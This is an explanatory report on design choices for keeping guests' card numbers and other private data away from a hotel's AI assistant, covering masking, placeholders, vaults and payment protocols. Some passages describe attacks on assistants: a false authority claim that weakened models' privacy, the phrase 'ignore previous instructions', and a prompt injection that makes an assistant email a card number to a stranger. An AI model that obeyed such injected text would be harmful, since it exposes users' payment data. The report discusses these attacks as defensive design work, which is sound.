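Masking does much less harm when the model only has to understand a text. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained classifiers on original documents and tested them on redacted ones. One task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The documents contained 86 private items on average. The researchers tried three kinds of mask and measured F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

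| Mask | XLM-RoBERTa | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Label, such as [PERSON] | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random characters | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| XXXX | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

No score fell by more than 0.03, and the gap stayed about the same in documents with far more private items. This makes sense because a violation doesn't depend on the applicant's name. In Xia and Park's file and credential tasks, by contrast, agents succeeded 2.5% of the time under generic redaction.

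The result covers only classification, so it is indirect evidence about summaries. An example in Saha and colleagues suggests how filtering might make a summary less useful. In a doctor's note about facial pain, the filter replaced "54-year-old" with [DATE]. The patient's age hardly matters for the classifier's task, which was only to recognise what the doctor was doing in the conversation, but a summary for the next doctor would be worse without it.

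Masking sometimes improves the output. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant that searches old tickets to help a government agency's technical support staff. Its developers replaced identifiers with labels in 81% of the tickets, and its answers improved. Before the change, it sometimes copied values from another person's old case into a new answer. Afterwards, it wrote a template for staff to fill in. A hotel that lets its assistant learn from past chats could expect the same benefit, because Brandt's old reference is no use to the next guest.

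The same project shows how masking can fail without anyone noticing. The software had collected a list of usernames to hide, which mistakenly included two common Romanian words. It masked those words throughout the collection for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages, until a developer saw one by chance in a search result. If the software had blocked those passages instead, someone would probably have noticed the missing text sooner.

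### Where each method fits

Blocking works best when no legitimate request needs an identifier. AWS suggests it for assistants that answer general questions from public documents. If a guest asks when the pool opens and pastes in her passport number, the assistant can refuse the message, and she can still get her answer by asking again without the number.

There is also a good case for blocking values that a company must never store, such as card security codes, which merchants may not keep after authorisation. A guest whose message is refused learns at once that the chat is the wrong place for the code, whereas if the code is silently masked, she may send it again. But the block has to happen before any system saves the message, because a hotel that keeps Bedrock's request log could refuse Brandt's message and still store her code. If the assistant can explain what it removed, masking only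 the code is better for her, because the rest of her request still reaches the assistant.

Masking is the better choice for copies that people read after the task is done. A manager can count how many guests asked to change their dates last month without seeing their booking references. Trainers can use masked transcripts to teach new staff, and an employee's screen can show only the last four digits of a card. AWS gives summaries of customer-service conversations as an example of masking.

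Even here, the hotel should check which identifiers it may need to search for later. If Brandt disputes the $60 charge, an employee will have to find her chat, but a search for her booking reference will return nothing if the transcript contains only {PHONE}. Storing the reference in a protected field beside the transcript would solve this without putting it back into the text.

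## Tokenization and placeholders

Once a filter masks Ms Brandt's booking reference, the assistant cannot recover it. With tokenization, the model can copy a substitute into a tool call, and the booking system still receives the ten digits it needs.

### Four kinds of substitute

A random vault token is a string that software generates at random and stores with the real value in a vault. The token does not depend on the real value, so a thief who steals only the token learns nothing about that value.

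Format-preserving encryption calculates the substitute from the original value and a secret key, and the substitute has the same length and kind of characters as the original. Brandt's reference becomes another ten-digit number, which fits any field made for the original. The company doesn't have to store a table of values, but anyone who obtains the key can reverse every substitute made with it.

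The US standards agency NIST approved two methods for this, FF1 and FF3, in 2016. Dworkin and Mouha (2025) report in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* that researchers then found attacks that work when there are few possible inputs, and other weaknesses in FF3. NIST changed FF3 in a 2019 draft revision, but the new version also had a weakness. The second draft, from February 2025, drops FF3 and keeps FF1. NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* still listed the revision as a draft in March 2026, and an overview from NIST (2017) still listed both methods as part of the standard that May. FF3 was therefore still in the official text, but a hotel choosing a method now should use FF1.

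The hotel should also avoid encrypting very short values this way. The 2016 standard recommended at least a million possible inputs, and the 2019 draft made that a requirement. A ten-digit reference has ten billion possible values, but the last four digits of a card have only ten thousand.

An encrypted card number looks like a card number but usually fails the Luhn check. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) used FF1 to encrypt card and phone numbers and a session vault for names and places. Of the encrypted card numbers, 8.5% passed the check, close to the 10% expected by chance. If a payment tool checks the number, the software has to restore the real one first.

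Card networks and payment processors issue payment tokens as substitutes for card numbers, often with limits on merchant, amount or time. A hotel can charge a token without converting it back into a card number, because the issuer matches the token to the card. Payment tokens do not help with booking references.

A placeholder, such as [CARD_1], is a substitute that the filter makes for one session and restores outside the model.

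| Substitute | What the model might receive | Who can recover the real value | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vault token | A random string | Components with access to the vault | Until the company deletes the entry |
| Format-preserving encryption | Another ten-digit number | Anyone with the key | As long as the company keeps the key |
| Payment token | A substitute card number | The network or processor | Often for a limited time |
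| Placeholder | [REF_1] | The filter | One session |

The hotel can combine them. If [CARD_1] stands for a payment token, the filter's own table doesn't have to contain a card number.

### One booking change, step by step

Suppose the filter recognises Brandt's booking reference this time. It stores the identifiers from her message in a table for the session and gives each one a placeholder. The hotel has decided in advance which tools may receive each type of value.

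| Placeholder | Stored value | Tools that may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| [NAME_1] | Brandt | Booking search |
| [REF_1] | 3048817265 | Booking search, booking change |
| [EMAIL_1] | brandt@example.com | Booking search, confirmation email |
| [CARD_1] | Her full card number | Payment |

The filter deletes her security code instead of storing it, because the hotel would have to erase every copy as soon as the bank replied. If the payment needs the code, she has to enter it somewhere else.

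The filter then swaps the placeholders into the text. The model receives a request from [NAME_1] to move booking [REF_1], with the new date as Brandt typed it. If she repeats her reference later, it should get the same placeholder so that the model doesn't treat it as a second booking. Xia and Park do this with a keyed hash, a calculation that turns the type and value into a fixed identifier. The key changes with each session, so the same email address gets a different identifier in the next one.

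Next, the model writes a tool call to look up the booking with surname [NAME_1] and reference [REF_1]. Models sometimes damage placeholders. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026), two small models wrote summaries and replies from documents with placeholders. In 760 answers about UK documents, the models altered 65 placeholders. The restoring software accepted small changes, such as a missing bracket, and there was only one placeholder it could not restore. But one model also invented 21 placeholders. An invented placeholder has no stored value, so the assistant has to ask the guest for the missing detail.

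Before restoring a value, the filter checks that the placeholder is in this session's table, that its type fits the field, and that the tool is allowed to receive the value. In Xia and Park's tests, similar checks rejected all 64 made-up invalid requests, including some with placeholders that were not in the table. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, one file path outside the permitted area got through.

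The filter now replaces [REF_1] with 3048817265 and sends the request. For a tool call, it should insert the stored value exactly. Beskorovainyi's software adjusts Russian names to the grammar of the sentence, and in the weaker model's answers it restored only 94.6% of name placeholders correctly. Most of the errors were wrong forms of surnames. Such an error is embarrassing in a letter, but it could keep a hotel from finding the guest in a booking search.

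The booking system's reply probably contains Brandt's email address and phone number, so the filter has to replace them before the model reads the reply. The email address becomes [EMAIL_1] again, and the phone number gets a new placeholder. The filter has to clean error messages too, because a message such as "no booking found for 3048817265" would give the model the number the filter had just hidden. The model then requests the new dates and the $60 charge, and both calls go through the same steps.

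If the filter again mistakes the booking reference for a phone number and labels it [PHONE_1], the mistake is recoverable, unlike with masking, because the digits are still in the table. The model may infer from Brandt's sentence that [PHONE_1] is her booking reference and put it in the right field. A strict type check would then block a phone number from being restored there, and the guest would be stuck again. The check could instead test the stored value, not the label, and allow any ten digits through to the booking search.

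### Why keep the value from the model at all?

A simpler design would let the model read all private values and instruct it not to reveal them. The *TRAP* test by Moon and colleagues has 500 cases. Each contains a document, such as a passport or payslip, and a task that requires the model to use at least one private value from the document in a tool call. In a separate run, a user asks for one of those values. The privacy score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't reveal it.

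Moon and colleagues tested 22 models. Every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks scored below 27% on privacy. GPT-5, for example, completed 72.2% and scored 12.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.0% and scored 6.6%.

These scores make the models look worse than they are. The standard instructions didn't mention privacy, and the question was direct, such as "What is the passport number?" Most people who give an assistant a document would want an answer. If Brandt asked for her own booking reference, a helpful reply would count as a leak.

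The tests with privacy instructions are better evidence. Moon and colleagues tried four instructions. One let the model use private information for its task but told it never to share any when asked. Stronger instructions improved privacy but lowered task accuracy. The researchers then used software to rewrite the instructions for some Claude and Qwen models, keeping changes only if they didn't lower the average of the privacy and accuracy scores. One Qwen model did slightly better than with the handwritten instructions, but its privacy score stayed below 50%. None of the 22 models tested is among today's strongest, which may handle such instructions better.

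An unverified statement about the user's authority, which anyone could type, could also change the result. For company documents, the researchers added a sentence saying that the user either was authorised, for example as a manager with full access, or was not. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score was 26.4 points lower with the claim of authority, and GPT-5's was 18.8 points lower. Cruder tricks, such as "ignore previous instructions", mostly made the models more careful.

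The researchers then replaced the private values with keys that only the tools could resolve. When they used perfect labels and the original files to decide what to cover, every model they tested scored 90% or more on privacy, with about the same task accuracy as before. Both scores fell when software had to find the labelled fields in an image or determine which fields were private. Some covers left part of a value visible, and others hid text that the task needed. A filter for text chat also has to find the private values, although it has no image covers to misplace.

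### Testing the impossibility theorem

Moon and colleagues also offer a proof that instructions and training can never be enough. Suppose that at every position in an attack the chance of triggering a leak is more than some fixed number ε, whatever happened before. For an attack with N positions, they derive

P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

As N grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, so a long enough attack almost certainly succeeds. They argue that ε is above zero because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Softmax is the calculation that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They conclude that only a design that keeps the private value away from the model can guarantee that the value doesn't leak.

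But softmax also gives a positive probability to values that the model has never seen. A model that writes ten random digits has a one in ten billion chance of writing Brandt's reference. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and N tries, the formula's result still approaches 1 as N grows. Rejecting every design that has a positive probability of writing the reference would therefore mean rejecting placeholders too.

The two designs differ in how likely each try is to produce the reference. If a model that has read the reference reveals it in 1% of independent tries, an attacker has an even chance of obtaining it after 69 tries. Random guessing would take about seven billion tries for the same chance, and the attacker would still need another way to recognise the right number among billions of wrong ones.

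The proof has other gaps. Softmax makes each probability positive but doesn't keep it above a fixed minimum throughout a conversation. If the chance of a leak started at 1% and halved after every try, the total chance could never exceed 2%, however long the attack lasted. The proof also doesn't apply to a model that always writes its most probable next token, because it never writes the others. Moon and colleagues used that setting in their own tests wherever the model allowed it.

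*TRAP* also assumes that any model which completes the task must have a point at which an attack can trigger a leak, which is close to what it sets out to prove. A model could write Brandt's reference in a tool call, which the attacker doesn't see, and refuse to write it in the chat. The models in *TRAP* did this badly, but that experimental result doesn't show that every model must.

The practical case for placeholders is still good. A designer can't easily measure ε for a model that has read a card number, and ε may change with the next model or the next trick. The chance of guessing a random ten-digit number is much easier to calculate.

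### How much of the value's form to keep

A placeholder can also hide too much. Xia and Park compared two kinds of reversible substitute on 200 software tasks, where generic redaction reduced the success rate to 2.5%. Typed placeholders gave a category, such as email or API key, followed by a code. The other substitutes kept more of the original structure.

| Model | Raw data | Typed placeholders | Structure kept |
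|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 100% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

In a file path, Xia and Park's SlotGuard hides the user's name, the company and the sensitive part of the file name. It keeps the folder name "legal" and the extension ".pdf", which the model needs to choose the right file and open it with the right program. It replaces passwords and access keys with false values in the same format, because a model may treat a label such as API_KEY as a missing key. In a small test, SlotGuard completed 10 of 12 tasks. It completed six without the false values, and also six with the false values but without the visible ends of the paths.

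Xia and Park built the typed placeholders from another tool's rules, and the tasks were about software repositories. A hotel booking is easier because Brandt's reference has no folder or file type, and the model only has to copy it into one field. [REF_1] would therefore probably do much better than 20.5 to 38.5%. A placeholder for an email address may still have to keep the domain so that the model can tell Brandt's work address from her private one.

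### One value in several forms

People seldom repeat themselves exactly. Brandt might give her full address in one message and later mention only the street. A filter that reuses a placeholder only for an exact match would treat the two as different places. In *PrivacyGuard*, Yuan and Li (2026) tackle this problem for assistants that operate a phone by reading its screen. Their software stores an address as one entry with separate parts and links later fragments to it. The model can also refer to one part, such as the city, by adding that part's name to the placeholder, and the software on the phone fills in the value.

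Yuan and Li tested this on ten kinds of phone task that required a protected phone number, address or part of an address. A Qwen model and a Gemini model each tried every kind three times. With exact matching, Qwen completed 8 of its 30 runs and Gemini completed 7. With linked forms and requests for parts, Qwen completed 17 and Gemini completed 20.

Most of the improvement came from the requests for parts. In 18 of each model's 30 runs, the task needed only part of an address. The exact-match version could not supply this, so it completed none of these runs, while the full system completed 6 with Qwen and 12 with Gemini. In the other 12 runs, a small sample, successes rose only slightly, from 8 to 11 with Qwen and from 7 to 8 with Gemini. On a more general test of 138 phone tasks, replacing values with placeholders instead of erasing them raised success from 50.0% to 56.5% with Qwen and from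 60.1% to 63.0% with Gemini, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

Linking can also join things that don't belong together. PrivacyGuard chose the most recently used entry that could match, and it chose the wrong one in 714 of 6,000 simulated cases, or about 12%. A more cautious rule, which created a new entry whenever several old ones could match, found the right entry less often, in 4,236 cases instead of 5,286. If the hotel's software confused Brandt's address with Mr Osei's, it could send her invoice to him, so the assistant should ask the guest when two entries match.

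### Values the model must calculate with

A substitute that works for copying may be useless for arithmetic. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested a small Llama model on 97 conversations, each containing two dates that they hid from the model. When they encrypted each date separately, the two stayed in the right order only 53.6% of the time, and none of the dates the model calculated from them were right. When they shifted both dates by the same number of days, the order was always right, and 97.9% of the calculated dates were correct.

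Shifting the dates confused the model about which were past and which were future, until the researchers also shifted the stated date of "today". Their method also deliberately changes the day of the week, so a Friday arrival could look like a Tuesday and the assistant might quote the wrong rate. The hotel would do better to leave Brandt's arrival date visible, or to have a tool calculate the price from the real date.

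### Missed values and revealing labels

Placeholders protect only the values that the filter finds. Beskorovainyi tested existing tools on 1,000 synthetic documents in each of two languages. The best tool left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the UK documents and 61% of the Russian ones. Excluding organisation names, which that tool doesn't look for, removes about half of the Russian failures.

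Such figures are higher for long documents. The UK documents contained about 26 relevant values each, so a tool that missed 3.3% of values at random would leave at least one visible in 58% of them. In short chat messages with five identifiers each, the same tool would fail about 15% of the time. Beskorovainyi's own tool failed in only 0.2% of the UK documents, but Beskorovainyi had developed the tool using the same generator that produced those documents.

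Guests can also split a value across messages. If Brandt sends eight digits of her card number in one message and eight in the next, neither half looks like a card number. Xia and Park planted 852 passwords and keys in test sessions, 200 of them split into fragments. Typed placeholders failed to protect all 200 until the software also tracked related fragments across the session.

The labels themselves reveal some information. If the hotel records passport numbers only for foreign guests, [PASSPORT_1] shows that the guest is foreign. Yuan and Li measured this leakage by comparing placeholders with plain erasure. Of roughly 5,100 values that a model could not recover after erasure, it could recover about 2.6% once the software added placeholders. This added risk is modest when the task needs the value, but there is no reason to accept it otherwise.

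### Restoring a value for the wrong recipient

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that the assistant reads, such as an instruction to email the guest's card number to a stranger. The model has only [CARD_1], but it can put that placeholder in the email, and a poorly designed filter will restore the number just before the email goes out. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't stop this kind of theft, and Yuan and Li leave the choice of recipient to the assistant's other software.

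The hotel's list of permitted tools protects the card number by allowing it to go only to the payment tool. The list also has to cover the chat window. If the filter restores every placeholder in the assistant's replies, anyone using Brandt's session can get her card number by asking for it, which removes the protection that Moon and colleagues measured.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter arrangement for access keys, which let one program use another. The model names a connection, such as the one to the software site GitHub, and a vault adds the key outside the model's reach, only for the web address configured for that connection. All 16 checks run in September 2026 gave the secure result. A request to GitHub succeeded, and the key didn't appear in the places the researchers searched or in requests to other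 sites.

The researchers work for the company that sells the vault, and they tested it in their own account. They didn't test redirects, which might forward a request to another address, or an attack on the permitted site itself. The 16 checks show that the design can work, but they don't measure how often it fails. One connection never worked because the vault sent the key in a form that the receiving service didn't accept.

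Even a perfect vault doesn't check whether a permitted action is a good idea. If the hotel's payment key allows any charge, a manipulated assistant could charge Brandt $600 instead of $60 without seeing the key or her card number. The hotel needs separate software to check the amount. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger from keys with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it. These ratings are their own judgements, but the small difference makes sense.

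### The vault as a target

A vault keeps a lot of valuable data in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to the store where customers kept keys for their applications, and advised affected customers to replace their keys. This doesn't prove that the intruders took or used every key, as Kenney and colleagues point out, but the customers still had to treat their keys as exposed.

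The hotel can limit the damage from a breach by storing less data. PrivacyGuard normally holds its table only in memory and deletes it after a period of inactivity, which was an hour in the experiments. An attacker would therefore find values from current chats, not from the past year. If the table contains payment tokens instead of card numbers, the stolen tokens may be of little use elsewhere.

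Once the table is gone, though, staff can't recover the original value from [REF_1] in an old transcript, any more than they could from a mask. For the few values staff will need again, such as booking references, the hotel can keep random tokens in a long-term vault with tighter access and let everything else expire with the session.

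## Moving the sensitive step to a secure channel

A placeholder hides Ms Brandt's card number from the model, but the number still travels through the hotel's chat, where the filter has to find it. A secure channel keeps the number out of the chat. The conversation pauses while she enters it somewhere else, and the assistant receives only a result, such as "paid" or "declined".

A secure channel can work for any value the model only has to pass on. It helps most with card details, especially the security code, because it leaves the hotel with no copies to erase. It usually isn't worth the effort for a booking reference, which guests can type into the chat at little risk.

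### A payment form inside the chat

Suppose the assistant has found Brandt's booking and told her that the later stay costs $60 more. She agrees, and the hotel collects the money through a form run by its payment processor.

| Step | What happens | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model calls a tool to request payment. The hotel's server looks up the price difference and asks the processor to open a payment session for $60. | "Waiting for payment" |
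| 2 | The processor returns a link to the session, and the chat window uses it to display the form. | Nothing |
| 3 | Brandt types in her card details, and her browser sends them directly to the processor. | Nothing |
| 4 | The processor charges the card. If the hotel may need to charge it again, the processor also issues a payment token. | Nothing |
| 5 | The processor notifies the hotel's server, which checks the session and the amount. | "Paid, $60, Visa ending in 4417" |
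| 6 | The hotel's software changes the dates, and the conversation resumes. | The new dates |

The server looks up the price itself so that a mistaken or manipulated model can't request $600. It also waits for the processor to confirm the payment instead of relying on Brandt's browser, because a dishonest guest could make the browser send a false confirmation.

The form looks like part of the chat, but it is a separate web page loaded from the processor's address inside a frame. Browsers prevent a page from reading what someone types into a frame from another site, so neither the chat software nor the privacy filter receives the card number. The hotel still has to protect its own page, because an attacker could replace the form there with a fake one.

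The hotel should also hold the new dates while Brandt pays, or another guest could take the room after she has paid for it. If the connection fails just after she presses "Pay", she may press it again, so the processor has to recognise the second request as a repeat. *Delegate payment*, part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents, solves a similar problem by having software reuse the same key when it retries a request. A repeat with the same key does not create a second payment token, and a request with the same key but different details produces an error.

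The payment system should report "declined", "expired" and "closed by the guest" to the assistant as separate results. If it reports only that Brandt hasn't paid, the assistant may tell her that her bank refused the card when she had actually closed the form to check her calendar.

Some guests will type their card number into the chat anyway, so the hotel still needs a filter, but it will have fewer numbers to catch. If 45 of the 50 guests in the earlier example used the form, the same filter would miss about one card number every five days instead of two a day.

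The same design works for values unrelated to payment. Mr Osei could enter his passport number in a form that sends it straight to the hotel's registration system, and the assistant would receive only the message "passport number recorded".

### Payment links

A text message can't contain a payment form, so the assistant has to send a link. The hotel's server opens a session as before, and Brandt visits the processor's page in her browser. The link should work for one booking and one amount, and only for a limited time. If her employer is paying, she can forward the link without sharing the rest of the chat.

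The link should not contain her reference or email address, because browsers and servers record the web addresses people visit. The page it opens shouldn't reveal much either. It needs the hotel's name, the amount and perhaps the dates of the stay, but not the guest's home address.

### Keypad entry during a call

If Brandt phones the hotel, she can enter her card number on the keypad. Each key sends a pair of tones, which equipment between her and the hotel's phone system can intercept. The equipment sends the digits to the processor and passes on only silence or a single flat tone. The voice assistant can stay on the line and help. For example, the equipment might report that she has entered 15 digits of a 16-digit number, without revealing any of them.

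The tones have to be intercepted before they reach the hotel's phone system. Otherwise that system is handling card data, and software can turn a recording of the tones back into digits. Some contact centres pause the recording while a caller gives card details, which keeps the number out of the recording. But a voice assistant that is still listening will receive the number and may write it into a transcript, so the hotel must keep the tones away from the speech software as well as the recorder.

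Keypad entry also avoids misheard digits, a problem with spoken card numbers. It works well for anything made only of digits, including security codes and dates of birth, but poorly for email addresses.

### Signing in instead of reciting identifiers

If Brandt signs in to her account on the hotel's website before she opens the chat, the hotel already knows who she is. She can write "move my March stay back a week", which contains no identifier for the filter to remove. The server attaches her account to the session, and the booking tools search only that account, so the assistant can't open another Ms Brandt's record by mistake. If she has two bookings in March, the assistant can ask which dates she means.

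Guests can also sign in when another company runs the assistant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol supports this through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another (Stripe, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*). Brandt would sign in on the hotel's own page and approve permissions, such as changing bookings. The assistant's company would receive an access token with those permissions instead of her password.

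This is much safer than giving the assistant Brandt's password. PCI SSC recommends that AI systems have their own credentials, which a company can track and revoke. If the assistant used Brandt's password, the hotel couldn't tell its actions from hers or cut off its access without locking her out too.

Many guests have no account, especially if they booked through a travel site. The hotel can instead send a one-time link or code to the email address on the booking. If it sends a code, a separate form is a better place to enter it than the chat, where the filter may remove it just as it removed her reference.

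### Transfer to a human agent

When a guest can't use any of these routes, or a request doesn't fit them, the assistant can pass the conversation to an employee. This keeps a card number away from the model provider but not from the hotel's staff, so the employee should normally send Brandt the same payment form.

A transfer doesn't help if the employee receives the same filtered messages as the assistant, as happens with Amazon Connect's filter. The hotel could avoid this by giving employees a different redaction setting, as Google Cloud allows, or by attaching the booking record to the transfer if the system has already found it.

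The employee also needs to know what Brandt wants, what the assistant has already changed and whether she has passed an identity check. A model can summarise her request, but the identity check result and the status of any payment should come directly from the systems that recorded them, because a model might wrongly write that she had passed or paid.

### Routing to a more trusted model

A company can instead leave the message intact and change which model reads it. A hotel might run a small model on its own servers for messages that contain private details and send the rest to a stronger model in the cloud. The private details then stay with the hotel, but a model that receives card numbers is subject to PCI DSS wherever it runs. This approach is therefore more useful for booking references and addresses than for card payments.

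Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, tested this idea on 1,300 synthetic prompts in which they had marked 4,014 sensitive items. A small local model classified each prompt as trivial or complex, and trivial prompts stayed on the device. For complex ones, the software replaced sensitive items with placeholders, and a local model then rephrased the text to remove other identifying details. The table shows the share of marked items that reached the cloud, counting partial matches of at least four characters.

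| Type of prompt | Prompts answered locally | Leakage with routing alone | Leakage with redaction alone | Leakage with routing, redaction and rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in ordinary text | 94.4% | 6.3% | 15.3% | 0.6% |
| Passwords and keys in configuration files | 74.7% | 24.2% | 31.8% | 6.4% |
| People identifiable from context | 54.0% | 46.8% | 95.0% | 43.6% |
| Company code | 38.0% | 59.9% | 58.5% | 31.3% |

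The 0.6% leakage rate is impressive, but it was mostly due to routing. The local model handled 472 of the 500 prompts with personal data, leaving only 28 for redaction and rephrasing to protect. The researchers generated the prompts from 18 simple templates, and a larger share of real messages may go to the cloud. They also didn't measure how good the local answers were. A company could eliminate leakage by answering everything locally, if it were willing to accept the quality of the small model's answers.

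The study did measure answer quality for redaction alone. A small model answered the original and redacted versions of each prompt, and a language model chose the better answer. The answer to the original prompt won 75–80% of the time, in samples of 50, 50 and 20 prompts. Agyemang and colleagues call the loss of quality modest. It is hard to tell from these figures whether it is, because a slightly less specific answer and a useless one both count as a loss.

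The standard detector missed 79.8% of employee numbers, which follow a company's own format. When the researchers added a pattern for that format, the leakage fell to zero. The hotel could likewise add a pattern for its booking references and use it to route messages containing them to its own model instead of masking the references.

Prompts that identified someone from context, such as one about a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor, were the hardest to protect. In a sample of 20, a judge model could still identify the person or company in at least 95% of cases after redaction, with or without rephrasing. For such text, Agyemang and colleagues suggest running a cloud model inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a server designed to keep the server's operator from reading the data. The user's software checks a signed record of the enclave's code before sending anything.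 The researchers built this check but did not run a full chat model in an enclave.

### Payments by the guest's own AI agent

Brandt might ask her own AI agent, rather than the hotel's assistant, to change the booking and pay the $60. The agent then needs a way to pay, and she needs to know that it can't spend more than she agreed to.

Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for such purchases. According to the protocol's overview, the agent opens a checkout session with the merchant, which returns the current items and total after every change. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, when the buyer pays with a card saved in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details and an allowance to the merchant's payment company. The payment company returns a token limited by that allowance, and OpenAI passes the token to the merchant to complete the purchase.

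For Brandt, the allowance would include a maximum of US$60, the hotel's identifier, the checkout session and an expiry time. All these fields are required, and the protocol currently supports only single-use allowances. The payment company enforces the limits when the hotel tries to charge the token, so a thief couldn't spend it elsewhere.

Card details still exist in this arrangement, but fewer companies handle them. Adyen, a payment company, requires agent platforms that use its version to meet PCI DSS Level 1, the most demanding level of assessment. OpenAI warns merchants that connecting directly to its delegated payment system means handling card data, and it limits direct connections to payment companies and Level 1 merchants with their own vaults. Most hotels would instead use a payment company's product, such as Stripe's shared payment token.

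Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes this token as a limited reference to a card stored in the agent's Stripe account. The hotel can see the card's brand or last four digits, but not the full number. The agent sets the maximum amount and expiry, and can revoke the token at any time. Here "agent" has to mean the company's ordinary software, not the language model. If the model could choose the limit, an attacker who manipulated the model could raise the limit before spending the money.

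The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this more explicitly. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves a purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run. The approval becomes a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorised. Everyone who checks a mandate must use deterministic code, ordinary software that gives the same result for the same input. PCI SSC's AI principles similarly advise against giving AI any task that requires someone to accept formal responsibility.

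If Brandt is present, the hotel first signs a description of the purchase, including the price. Her agent sends it to the trusted surface, where she reads and approves it. The agent then shows the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as the company that runs her digital wallet, and receives a payment credential. It passes the credential to the hotel along with a second mandate covering the purchase. Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the hotel's description. If the agent changed the price or the dates after she approved them, the code would no longer match. PayPal says the advantage of dividing the roles this way is that card data and authentication stay with the credential provider.

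According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this process, because the buyer is there to approve the final purchase. The mandates are more useful when the buyer is absent. In that case, Brandt could approve limits in advance, and her agent could sign the final purchase with its own key. The credential provider would check that the payment fell within her limits before releasing a credential.

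AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the amount, payee, date and number of repeat payments, among other things. In its worked example, a user allows up to $200 at one shop for an hour, and the agent spends $199. Some limits require records of earlier payments. To enforce a monthly budget, whoever checks the mandate has to add up all the earlier payments made under it. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another advance approval until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that the agent can't buy several things on one approval. A compromised agent could ignore that rule, so the credential provider should keep its own record of the approvals it has honoured.

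The specification is still inconsistent in places. It defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, but a short example gives a maximum of 100.50. If the agent's software wrote the limit in dollars and the credential provider read it in cents, the limit would be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

These limits control how much an agent spends and where, but they don't ensure that the purchase is correct. An agent with a $200 limit at the right hotel could book the wrong week for $199 and pass every payment check. To prevent this, Brandt would have to include the dates in the limits or approve the final booking herself.

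### Card networks and the ChatGPT Wallet

Visa and Mastercard run their own schemes. Visa gives each agent its own tokens for a user's card, and the user confirms a purchase instruction with a passkey, a sign-in method tied to a device. Mastercard's tokens come with information about the purchase, including the cart's contents, the spending limits and how long the approval lasts. Mastercard suggests that merchants use this information as evidence in disputes. It has also published Verifiable Intent, an open specification for proving what a user authorised, designed to work with other companies' protocols.

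In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users add a card once, then review each purchase and approve it with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID. The card network then issues a payment token, and neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card details. OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases entirely in future, within limits on spending, category or time.

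| Scheme | What the user approves | What the agent can use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | A purchase, including its total | A single-use token for one merchant and checkout session | Latest specification dated April 2026; Stripe's token marked "private preview" in its documentation |
| AP2 | A final purchase, or limits on a later one | Signed mandates and a payment credential | Version 0.2 |
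| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A purchase instruction | A token specific to the agent | Documentation open to merchants and independent developers |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A purchase, with limits and a validity period | An "agentic token" | Verifiable Intent specification published |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Each purchase separately | A token from the card network | Pro subscribers in the US |

A good specification doesn't guarantee that merchants will use it. ACP first appeared with OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the feature in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Eco, a company that writes about payment technology, reports that only about a dozen Shopify merchants ever went live. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI instead promises a payment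 method that businesses can accept with their existing systems.

That promise raises a new filtering problem, because a ChatGPT Wallet token has its own card number, security code and expiry date and so looks like a real card. Visa also lets agents enter payment credentials in a merchant's ordinary web form. If Brandt's agent sent such a number to the hotel's chat, the privacy filter would probably remove it, even though the token exists to make payment safer. The hotel's assistant should direct agents to the payment form, as it does with people.

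Other defences may stop the agent before it gets that far. OpenAI warns that some websites block agents by accident and that fraud-detection systems may reject agents' purchases. Some companies block agents on purpose. Constantin reports that United Airlines announced it would stop them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that merchants still lack a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's purchase.

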